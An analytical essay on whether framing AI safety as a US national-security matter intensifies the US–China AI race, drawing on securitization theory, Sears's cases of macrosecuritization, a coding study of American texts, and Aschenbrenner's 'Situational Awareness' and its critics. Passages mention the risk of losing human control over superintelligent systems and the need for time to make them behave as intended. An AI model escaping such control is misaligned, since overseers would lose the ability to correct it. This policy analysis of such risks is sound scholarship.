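# Whether national-security framing of AI safety intensifies the US–China race

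## The question and what would count as an answer

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether from misuse, accidents or loss of human control. In the United States, some of its advocates present it as a matter of national security, meaning the protection of the American state, and they often add that safety depends on staying ahead of China. Critics, many of whom draw on securitization theory (an account of how issues come to be treated as threats to survival), argue that this framing intensifies the rivalry between the two countries and makes agreement on shared dangers less likely. Defenders reply that only national-security institutions can enforce safety measures, and that rival states have reduced shared dangers in the past because each saw them as threats to itself.

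The United States and China already compete in AI. The dispute is over whether framing AI safety as a national-security issue causes them to compete more intensely than they otherwise would.

### The technology and the two countries

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train and run them on very large numbers of specialised chips. The industry calls these chips and the processing power they supply compute. Compute matters to governments because officials can count chips and stop them at a border. The United States does this through export controls, which are legal limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad. Here they mainly cover advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. DW reports that Chinese firms, facing curbs on high-end chips, focused on dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology.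 Many of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is responsible for testing frontier models within the US government. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

In late 2026 the United States leads and China follows some months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a combined index, finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that leading Chinese model about eight months behind in April 2026. Estimates of that size had reassured American policymakers until July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest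 Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios's *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But The Decoder notes that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in CAISI's tests of cyber capability.

Later estimates of the gap depend on how it is measured. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a performance gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gave a lag of up to nine months and listed export controls among the causes. The two figures are probably closer than they look, since a small difference in test scores can take months to close. China Daily is a state newspaper and has an interest in using the more flattering measure.

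### "Super intelligence"

In Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. The new term therefore includes even spam filters. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old wording. The president's science adviser must now propose a new legal definition, so the two terms may not stay equivalent.

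People outside the federal government usually spell "superintelligence" as one word and use it much more narrowly. It typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence use the word in this sense, but a federal agency that announces a "super intelligence" project means AI in general. Both senses now appear in the same news stories.

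Officials have adopted the term "super intelligence" unevenly. Giella found "Super Intelligence" and "AI" on the same State Department page, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Others insist on the new term. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who had said "AI" during a briefing on a nationwide halt to air traffic. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both governments had agreed to use the term, so it appears in American accounts of the 2026 summits.

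### Three claims that often travel together

Arguments that frame AI safety as a national-security issue tend to combine three claims: that advanced AI is dangerous enough to concern the state, that China is the threat, and that America must stay ahead.

Official texts combine AI security with competition against other countries. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and security. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the order's purposes as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. A one-page summary from the House Republican Policy Committee, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds protecting American technological advantages from foreign adversaries. CAISI's duties are similarly mixed.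 It tests commercial models and works with companies on good practice, but NIST also lists assessing "adversary AI systems" among CAISI's tasks and counts CAISI as part of the effort to advance American leadership.

A person can still believe that AI is dangerous enough to concern the state without believing that China is the threat. The political scientist James Fearon comes close to this position in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Fearon argues that AGI would not free any country from the danger of nuclear retaliation, so even a state with a huge lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He sees the primary danger in individuals and small groups who could use such systems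 to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, which would be a national-security problem even without China.

People can consider AI dangerous without believing that America must stay ahead. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and, as Giella reports, called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He would be unlikely to ask for a pause if his main concern were the American lead.

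The wish to stay ahead can also appear on its own. The front page of the White House's AI site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, reads: "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The page names no rival, and the reasons it gives are global standards and economic and security rewards. A January 2025 order, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, had already made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

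A serious argument, however, connects the danger of AI to the American lead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) want American companies to slow down, even if no deal with China proves possible, so that safety and security work has more time. They therefore ask how large the gap between the two countries would be if America slowed down. Some of China's capability is homegrown, but some derives from the United States, e.g. through smuggled chips or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). If American developers slowed down and the United States also cut off these sources, Chinese developers might close the gap less quickly than the usual figures suggest. On this reasoning, a lead is worth having because it gives more time for caution. This purpose is very different from the one on the White House page, though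 both lead to a demand for tighter controls on China.

People can make one of these claims without the other, so the claims can have different effects. If a survey found that talk of a Chinese threat made voters more supportive of racing, we still wouldn't know whether talk of AI as a danger to the state did the same.

### What "intensifies" means

The word "race" has no agreed definition in this debate. The editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues did not impose one on their contributors, and they cite a separate article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre which distinguishes five races between the United States and China alone. It is more useful to define intensification by outcomes that an outsider could observe:

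- faster development, e.g. larger budgets, shorter intervals between models or quicker permits for data centres;
- wider restrictions on the sale of chips, on access to models or on the movement of researchers and money;
- more secrecy, where companies or agencies withhold findings that they would once have published;
- thinner safety margins, such as less testing before release or a greater readiness to release a model with known faults;
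- agreements lost or not attempted.

None of these is bad by definition. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as systems become more capable. Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether speed is dangerous, but they could still agree on whether development had sped up, which is enough to start on the causal question.

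The outcomes can also change in different directions. Export controls widen restrictions, but if they work, they slow development in China. A government might also increase secrecy to protect a safety margin, for instance by withholding a test result that would help someone build a weapon. Anyone who claims that the framing "intensifies the race" therefore needs to say which outcome has changed, and in which country.

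Agreements lost because of the framing are the hardest effect to observe. Unlike a budget or an export rule, a proposal that no official thought worth making usually leaves no record.

### Separating the framing from the rivalry

The framing's effect is hard to prove, mainly because the United States and China would compete over technology, trade and military power even if nobody had ever described AI safety as a national-security matter. Chinese progress puts pressure on Washington without any help from safety advocates, as Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* a few days after the release of Kimi K3. Suppose the US government tightened export controls after such a release, and officials defended the decision in the language of national security. The public record would look much the same whether the language drove the decision or the release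 drove both.

The rivalry can also produce the framing. When officials are already preoccupied with China, advocates have good reason to make the case for safety in terms those officials accept.

Answering the question requires comparing the actual world with one in which the US–China rivalry is the same but AI safety is framed differently. The answer may depend on which alternative is chosen. Advocates might have presented AI safety as consumer protection or as protection against a danger to all of humanity, or they might have failed to interest the government at all. The national-security framing could look harmful compared with a successful appeal to common danger and fairly harmless compared with official indifference, so critics and defenders might both be right about the comparison each has in mind.

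The rivalry also cannot be held entirely constant. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever its actual state. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a disarming advantage may still attack first. If such beliefs are part of the rivalry, and the framing changes them, then the framing works partly by altering the rivalry itself. The comparison can therefore hold chip stocks, model capabilities and military forces fixed, but not fear of the rival, because the framing might change it.

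We can't rerun history without the national-security framing, so the evidence is indirect. One kind is the sequence of events. If restrictions widened soon after officials' language changed, while the gap between American and Chinese models stayed the same, the framing would become a more plausible cause. If restrictions followed each Chinese advance regardless of what officials said, the rivalry would be the better explanation. Sequence can also count against a strong version of the critics' claim, that race language rules out any agreement. Berkowitz points out that Trump's administration agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with Beijing after Trump had said that the main thing in the AI race was beating China. Race language may still have ruled out better agreements.

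Orders, speeches and strategies record the reasons officials gave, and sometimes when one reason replaced another. The executive order that began the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, is a fairly typical case. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* notes that the order compares the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project and makes it a cornerstone of national-security strategy. The order combines faster development with security language, but officials also use such language to win support for programmes they wanted for other reasons. A text can seldom settle whether its drafters started with a security concern or with a wish for faster development. Private records, or testimony about what changed a decision-maker's mind, would be stronger evidence than a published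 justification.

In a mathematical model of a race, a researcher can raise each side's fear of losing, leave its actual capabilities unchanged, and work out whether it then spends less on safety. Researchers cannot isolate one factor like this in the historical record. But the answer is only as reliable as the model's assumptions, and a model cannot show that any particular speech raised anyone's fear.

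History, especially the Cold War, offers cases in which bitter rivals described a shared danger differently at different times. These cases are few, and nuclear weapons differ from AI in a way that affects agreements. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and infrastructure that outsiders can observe, whereas the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors would have to look deep into a rival's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. An AI agreement could therefore fail because there was no acceptable way to verify it, regardless of how the two governments described the danger.

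## How an issue comes to be treated as a matter of security

Critics of the national-security framing take much of their argument from securitization theory. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde fully developed the theory in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. All three worked at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, so scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. They define securitization as the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures.

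Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, trace the theory to a 1989 working paper in which Wæver borrowed the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that some sentences perform actions instead of describing things. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, changes the situation. Wæver thought that a state official who calls something a security problem also changes the situation, because the official thereby claims a special right to use any means to stop it.

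### The five parts, with an AI example

The 1998 account has five parts: a speaker, a threat, a thing in danger, an audience and a set of exceptional measures. A 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, contains or implies all five. The Commission proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of AGI. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) cites this proposal as an example of how far security language can widen the range of acceptable policies.

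In this case, the commission is the speaker, or securitizing actor. Political leaders, bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups can all take this role, so an AI safety organisation could too. But the speaker's standing matters, and a commission that Congress created has an advantage over most campaigners.

The speaker presents something as a threat to survival, and here the comparison to the Manhattan Project conveys most of that threat. The United States ran the project during the Second World War because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When a commission on China proposes a similar programme for AGI, readers are likely to infer that China might build AGI first, with consequences on a similar scale.

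The referent object is whatever the speaker says is in danger. It is usually a state, and for the commission it is the United States. When a speaker names something larger than a state, up to all of humanity, scholars call the process macrosecuritization.

So far the commission has only made a securitizing move, an attempt to have an issue accepted as a threat to survival. The move succeeds only if the relevant audience agrees. Here the audience was Congress, which would have to pay for the programme. The speaker's standing and the setting both affect the audience's response, and a period of open rivalry with China was a favourable setting.

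Agreement makes exceptional measures possible, which might include secrecy, emergency spending or the suspension of civil liberties. The 1998 book, quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), describes a move that "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". The Manhattan Project, for example, combined huge spending with extreme secrecy. However, the book sets a fairly low bar, because the speaker only has to win enough support to make emergency measures possible, even if the government never adopts them.

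It is hard to say whether the commission's move succeeded. The president's order on the Genesis Mission also invoked the Manhattan Project, but that is weak evidence that Congress accepted the commission's argument. Votes, budgets and the reasons members of Congress gave for them would be better evidence.

### Real threats and the choice to call them security

Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, in *‘Securitization’ revisited* (2016), describe securitization theory as agnostic about whether threats are real. They accept that facts about the world can help explain why a community comes to believe in a threat, but argue that evidence alone cannot explain it, since the community's interests and needs also shape the belief.

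Securitization theory is about how officials decide which institutions should handle a problem. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen would be dangerous whatever officials called it, but they would still have to decide whether to give the problem to product regulators, health agencies or the armed forces. Defenders of the national-security framing therefore do not refute its critics by proving that AI is dangerous, and critics can show that the danger has been securitized without casting doubt on it.

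### Why Wæver preferred less security

Desecuritization means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver based his preference for it largely on the Cold War in Europe. The communist governments of Eastern Europe regarded almost any contact between their societies and the West as potentially destabilising. Once they labelled a challenge a security matter, they could use any means against it. People who wanted change therefore had to avoid provoking that response.

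Willy Brandt's West German policy of détente did this by first accepting the status quo, which left Eastern governments with fewer threats to cite as excuses for repression. Wæver's slogan for the approach was "less security, more politics!" He argues that détente helped to soften the regimes over the years, and that in the final crisis of 1989 nobody in the ruling elites was willing to call the country to order. He does not credit détente with bringing the regimes down.

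The same essay discusses environmental damage, which activists and some officials had begun to call a security problem because the word attracts attention and resources. Wæver collected several warnings against this. Security policy traditionally deals with hostile intentions, while most environmental harm is unintended. Calling it a security problem also invites a centralised state response, even where that suits the problem badly. And it encourages people to think in terms of "us" and "them" and look for threats abroad, which distracts them from their own part in the damage.

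The case against the national-security framing of AI safety is largely an application of that last warning. If Americans come to think of dangerous AI as Chinese AI, they may pay less attention to accidents that American companies could cause. The warning applies much better to accidents and loss of control than to dangers that involve hostile intentions, such as cyberattacks by a foreign state.

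Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, notes that Wæver regards desecuritization as the better long-term aim but accepts that some prospects are bad enough to justify securitization "in order to block the worst". She also explains why securitization is hard to reverse. Officials with exceptional powers can withhold information that might lead the public to demand a return to ordinary politics. A leader also can't desecuritize an issue just by declaring that it is no longer a threat, since the declaration keeps the discussion on threats. If Hansen is right, safety advocates who use security language to get a hearing may find it hard to drop later.

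### Criticisms of the theory

The most common complaint is that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde made success depend on the audience's agreement but wrote little about who belongs to the audience or how a researcher could tell that it had agreed. Stritzel (2007) sees a deeper tension between the idea that calling something "security" can change a situation by itself and the idea that an audience must be persuaded, since the audience would hardly matter if the word had that power alone.

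Wæver has conceded that the term "audience" needs a better definition. Later scholars tried to supply one by distinguishing several audiences. In Paul Roe's study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win the moral support of the British public but obtained the formal agreement of Parliament, and he needed only the second to go to war. Balzacq and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the "enabling audience", whose agreement allows someone to act.

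For AI, the enabling audience depends on the measure. A new Manhattan Project would need funding from Congress, but the Commerce Department can tighten many export controls without a new vote. Scholars have also not settled whether the audience must accept the claim of a threat, the proposed response, or both. Members of Congress could agree that AGI is a grave danger and still oppose racing to build it.

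McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, objects that the framework is too narrow because it concentrates on speeches by dominant actors, the moment when they intervene and the naming of threats. Paris School scholars such as Didier Bigo make the related criticism that officials often turn an issue into a security matter through routine work, without any dramatic speech. Their main example is migration into Europe, which became a security matter largely through border agencies, shared databases and the profiling of travellers. A study in this tradition by Basaran found that ordinary laws had created airport waiting zones, which many people would regard as exceptional.

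This criticism matters for AI because much of the American government's work on AI is routine. When CAISI staff routinely assess "adversary AI systems", they may do more to establish AI as a security matter than a presidential speech would. Hansen replies on behalf of the Copenhagen School that such routines either rest on earlier consent or lack it, in which case opponents can publicise them and force politicians to defend or curtail them. Her reply is convincing for routines that outsiders can see, but much less so for classified work.

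The theory is also better at describing past cases than at predicting new ones. Wæver admits that only hindsight shows how much legitimacy people had when they claimed to speak for a threatened society. Researchers have mostly studied successful cases, and they have no agreed test of success. For instance, most scholars of European migration policy think that the EU securitized migration. But Christina Boswell found few attempts to link migration with terrorism in public debate after the attacks of September 2001, and concluded that securitization had not occurred.

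American officials and experts warned repeatedly in the 1990s that cyber-threats endangered national security, but exceptional measures remained rare, even after 2001. Myriam Dunn Cavelty regards this as a failed securitization. Private companies ran much of the infrastructure at risk, and the countermeasures relied on risk analysis and risk management. Private companies also build nearly all frontier AI models, so warnings about AI could have similarly limited effects.

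Russia's response to HIV/AIDS bears more directly on how a rival state might react. Russian leaders at first rejected the idea that the disease was a security threat because they considered the idea a Western construction, but they later adopted it. Balzacq and colleagues conclude from examples like this that nobody can predict with certainty how Western securitizing moves will affect non-Western countries. Some scholars hope to improve on this with process tracing, reconstructing a decision step by step to find out why a particular move succeeded when it did. Until someone does that for AI, the theory offers a plausible account of how American language could affect American policy, but claims about how Beijing responds need evidence from China.

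### Threat logic and risk logic

Officials can treat an issue as a security matter without declaring an emergency, as they did with cyber-security. Olaf Corry, who studied climate policy, explained the difference by distinguishing two ways of speaking about security. Threat logic names an enemy or another direct cause of harm and calls for exceptional measures. Risk logic names conditions that could cause harm and calls for precaution. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare both with ordinary politics, using a scheme adapted from work on climate adaptation by Mark Rhinard and colleagues:

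| | What speakers describe | What they call for | What this licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat logic | A direct danger to the survival of something valued | Defence against the danger | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action |
| Risk logic | Conditions that could lead to harm | Better governance and more resilience | Precautionary measures, including safety margins |
| Ordinary politics | A matter that government can measure and adjust | The greatest overall benefit | Trade-offs with other goods |

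Officials can apply either logic to the same danger. If a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, an official using threat logic might warn that a hostile state will exploit such models, and ask for secrecy and a crash programme to stay ahead of it. An official using risk logic might impose precautions that would make sense even if America had no enemies, such as requiring developers to limit what their models can do in biology and requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders more carefully.

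Risk logic also has drawbacks. It can spread a vague, lasting sense of insecurity and make surveillance seem normal, while threat logic can keep a country in a permanent state of crisis and divert money from other needs. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer to handle many AI problems through ordinary politics. They point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, imposed duties similar to those already in place in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries.

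However, they do not think ordinary politics could deliver everything. They think securitization would probably have to come first for a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every AI model above a certain capability. This is a problem for critics of the national-security framing who also want strict controls on AI.

### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used the distinction between threat and risk to examine how American institutions talk about AI. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". Most of the codes came from securitization theory, and they added others after a first round of reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and how often two codes appeared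 together.

"Security" was the most frequent code, used 1,367 times, followed by "risk", used 1,135 times. "Threat" was used 383 times and "adversary" 255 times. "Security" appeared with "risk" 145 times, with "threat" 90 times and with "adversary" 25 times.

Relative to how often each code was used, "threat" had the closest connection with "security". "Security" accompanied roughly 23 percent of the uses of "threat", 13 percent of the uses of "risk" and 10 percent of the uses of "adversary". Because "risk" was a much more common code overall, the raw overlaps may overstate how much American institutions discuss AI security in terms of risk.

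The two logics are more distinct in other pairs. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times, but with "risk" 27 times.

The study found the sharpest contrasts between government bodies. In Biden's 2023 order, "risk" made up 42.24 percent of all codings, "regulation" 20.32 percent and "militarization" only 1.60 percent. The study classifies the order as risk logic, though still as a form of securitization, because it names national security as something that AI could endanger. The pattern is nearly reversed in the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. In that report, "militarization" made up 10.67 percent of codings and "regulation" 3.34 percent, and there were 696 references to China. In a 2020 Congressional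 Research Service report on AI and national security, "militarization" reached 43.7 percent. A 2024 State Department statement on AI and sustainable development used neither logic.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute these contrasts mainly to the institutions' mandates. They also considered whether the party in power made a difference, since the threat-oriented texts came mostly from Trump's first term and the risk-oriented ones from Biden's. They had too few texts to decide, and an order that Trump signed in 2020 leaned towards risk. Part of the explanation is probably that an order setting rules for developers will cover regulation more than a report on military uses of AI will, whatever its writers think of China.

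Outside government, most of the technical and scientific texts presented humanity as under threat. One was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The authors classify it as threat logic despite the word "risk", because it refers to extinction and implies measures beyond normal risk management. They assign three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety to risk logic, because these ask for research and international governance without emergency powers. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, was an exception because it presented the "free world", led by the United States, as under threat from rivals such as China.

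These classifications involve a good deal of judgement. The Center for AI Safety's statement contains the word "risk" and names no enemy, so another reader might have put it under risk logic. The authors do not report whether a second coder, working separately, would have made the same choices.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risks allows more durable and cooperative responses than identifying threats does, and that governments should bring AI into conventional policymaking where they can. They accept that national securitization can produce swift action but think it can also obstruct global agreements. Both work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study and is presumably somewhat sympathetic to risk management.

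They add a qualification that helps defenders of the national-security framing. In their view, the effect of securitization depends less on whether a speaker wants to protect a nation or humanity than on how the speaker describes the threat and which measures follow. If Washington made AI companies guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against Chinese theft, the precautions would also make the weights harder for terrorists to obtain.

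The coding supports only part of the conclusion. It shows that American institutions have described AI in different ways, and that some named an adversary far more often than others. It can't show how common each logic is in American debate as a whole, because the authors selected government documents that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats. The government texts they discuss by name date from 2019 to 2024, before Trump's second-term orders.

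A study of 25 American texts describes their language but does not examine what Chinese officials read, believed or did in response. Its argument that national securitization can worsen the race relies on other work, including a doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears on great-power rivalry and simulation games of AI races by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Testing that argument with the study's own method would require comparing changes in American language with later decisions in Beijing.

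## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

The argument that treating shared dangers as matters of national security makes them worse owes most to Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who finished a doctoral thesis on the subject shortly before his death in March 2023. Sears asked why states so often fail to deal with dangers that could destroy civilisation, and concluded that great powers can act together when they see such a danger as a threat to humanity, but tend to fail when each sees it mainly as a contest with its rivals.

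### Security above the level of the state

Sears built on macrosecuritization, a concept that Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). They observed that securitization theory had mostly dealt with states and similar groups. Such groups easily come to see one another as threats, while a speaker who wants to protect the whole world struggles to find an audience. Humanity has no body that can act for it in the way that Congress can fund a programme to protect the United States.

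The referent object in macrosecuritization, meaning the thing to be protected, can be humanity, but it can also be a religion, a civilisation or a political order such as the "free world". During the Cold War, each bloc claimed to defend a way of life that would benefit everyone, and each named the other as the threat. These claims also helped allies put aside smaller quarrels. A shared fear of AI might restrain the US–China rivalry in a similar way, but only if both governments saw the technology itself, rather than each other, as the danger.

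### Sears's ten cases

There is no world government to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the great powers decide between them whether anyone acts. According to Sears's thesis abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the view that the technology threatens humanity and the remedy is mutual restraint competes within each great power with the view that a rival threatens the nation and the remedy is strength. Sears thought three conditions decided which view won: how stable the balance of power was, how much influence the competing domestic groups had, and what political leaders believed about the threat. Macrosecuritization fails, in his words, when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

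He looked at ten attempts to present a danger as a threat to all of humanity, and counted four as at least partial successes:

| Danger | Sears's verdict | What the great powers did |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy without international control (1942–46) | Failure | Could not agree on a plan |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Partial success | Backed a 1968 treaty against it |
| Biological weapons (1968–72) | Partial success | Agreed to ban them |
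| Nuclear winter (smoke from a nuclear war blocking sunlight) | Partial success | Cut their arsenals in later years |
| Ozone hole | Partial success | Phased out the chemicals responsible |
| Global warming | Failure | Set targets but kept burning fossil fuels |
| Continued existence of nuclear weapons | Failure | Stayed out of the 2017 treaty banning them |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Cut emissions too slowly |
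| Biodiversity loss | Failure | Did too little to halt it |
| Artificial intelligence (2014 onwards) | Failure | Competed for the lead |

Sears studied only three of these in detail: atomic energy, biological weapons and AI.

Ten cases are a small sample, and they are not independent, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. The nuclear cases are still useful because they involve the same weapons but had different outcomes. The 1968 treaty served the interests of five states by letting them keep their bombs while discouraging all others from building any. A complete ban would have required those five to give up their arsenals. Campaigners appealed to the survival of humanity in both cases, so the difference in outcome probably had more to do with what the great powers stood to lose.

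How much countries had to give up to address a threat could explain other cases too. Manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but fossil fuels were harder to replace because they powered most of the world economy. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, when the United States already had a nuclear deterrent and officials doubted that germ weapons had much military use.

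It is unclear where AI belongs on this scale. Supporters of a moratorium point out that a halt to frontier development would directly affect a small number of companies, while cutting emissions affects nearly everyone. But governments expect economic and military gains from frontier models that nobody expected from refrigerants, and in that respect giving up AI looks more like giving up a nuclear arsenal.

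Sears's verdicts are also open to dispute. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, questions whether the ban on biological weapons was a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also suggests that Sears should have included the limits on anti-ballistic missiles as a good example of great-power cooperation. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, judge more strictly than Sears and find that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far. They look for an explanation in how people think about time, because anyone who accepts a macrosecuritizing claim must also accept that humanity's time may be finite. If that is the obstacle, replacing a national-security framing with one about protecting humanity would not remove it.

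Part of the link between framing and failure comes from Sears's definitions. He defined macrosecuritization failure as a failure to get states to respond well enough to reduce the danger. Such a failure is therefore dangerous by definition, but the definition doesn't show that the national frame caused it. To show that, a researcher would have to establish that the national frame prevailed first and that states then rejected a remedy they would otherwise have accepted.

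Rivalry might also produce both the national frame and the failure to agree. Sears's theory allows for this, since an unstable balance of power is one of the conditions that favour the national account. The most useful comparison is between atomic energy in the 1940s and biological weapons around 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union were allies against Germany for most of the first period and adversaries throughout the second, yet they reached agreement only in the second, so rivalry alone does not prevent an agreement. By then, however, both had large nuclear arsenals and relations were improving, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the frame from the effect of a steadier balance of power.

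Sears's cases are consistent with the claim that the national frame obstructs cooperation, but they fit about equally well with the simpler explanation that great powers cooperate when they have to give up little to do so.

### Who speaks for humanity

Even if the humanity-wide frame makes action more likely, the action may not be benign. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that whoever defines humanity also decides how to protect it, so a dominant state could pass off its own interests as everyone's. They fear that a "global security elite" would do the protecting, within the existing hierarchy of states.

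Hobson and Corry also worry about combining emergency powers with risk logic, because there is no obvious limit to what merely possible harm could justify. Their main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads towards surveillance of the entire planet.

Sears saw at least part of this problem. Belfield quotes him asking who defines "humanity" and for what ends, and admitting that his own work had obscured differences between people. A global licensing system for frontier models would raise the same question in practice. If American officials ran it in humanity's name, countries without such models might see it as little different from an American monopoly.

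### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Much of its argument is about safety, though critics often treat the essay as simply a call to race.

Aschenbrenner expects AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond human ability, follows about a year later. He thinks whoever has it would gain a decisive military advantage. *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on international competition, warns that authoritarian governments could use it for conquest abroad and total control at home. Aschenbrenner thinks China could compete, especially if it stole the weights of an American model. *Summary of Situational Awareness* notes that he also considers American safety work largely irrelevant if another country can steal the finished system and run it with less care.

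He thinks the worst situation is a close race in which both sides abandon caution because each fears the other will get superintelligence first. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too," he writes. With a lead of one or two years, the United States could spend an extra six months making sure a superintelligent system behaved as intended, and could also use the time to prepare defences against new weapons. A lead of one or two months would allow very little of this.

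In the final chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he calls his position "AGI Realism". It holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that the United States must stay ahead, and that the people in charge must not botch the job. He scorns enthusiasts for faster AI who deny the risks. He wants the government to run a secure national project because he doubts that private companies can protect or manage superintelligence.

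This depends largely on his view that the technical problem of controlling superintelligence is hard but probably solvable, perhaps within months if researchers have room to work. If so, a one-year lead could be enough. If the problem takes decades, or if nobody can tell whether they have solved it, that lead would mostly determine which country has the accident. Formal models of races can examine how much a larger lead encourages caution.

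### The replies

A detailed July 2024 criticism of Aschenbrenner's essay applied Sears's thesis to it. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the risk that AGI poses to humanity, while three referred to an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner also wrote that the scenario that worried him most was China or another adversary stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before superintelligence.

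The counts are reasonable evidence of emphasis but poor evidence of his reasoning, because "national security" is a stock phrase, while a writer can describe the danger to humanity in many ways. The essay also treats controlling superintelligent systems as a serious technical problem that needs a lot of money and effort. The text itself shows his referent object more clearly than the counts do. He mainly wants to protect the United States and the "free world", and he believes the rest of humanity will benefit if they win.

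The critic's better argument is that a government might never use its lead for safety. To build the lead, officials would have to convince the country that its survival depended on superintelligence, and then convince it that slowing down was safe. American officials have misjudged such races before. The Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb effort had failed, and in the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" that did not exist. Hansen's point that exceptional powers are hard to reverse also supports the critic. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on securitizing AI and then desecuritizing it on a tight schedule, but he does not explain who would desecuritize it.

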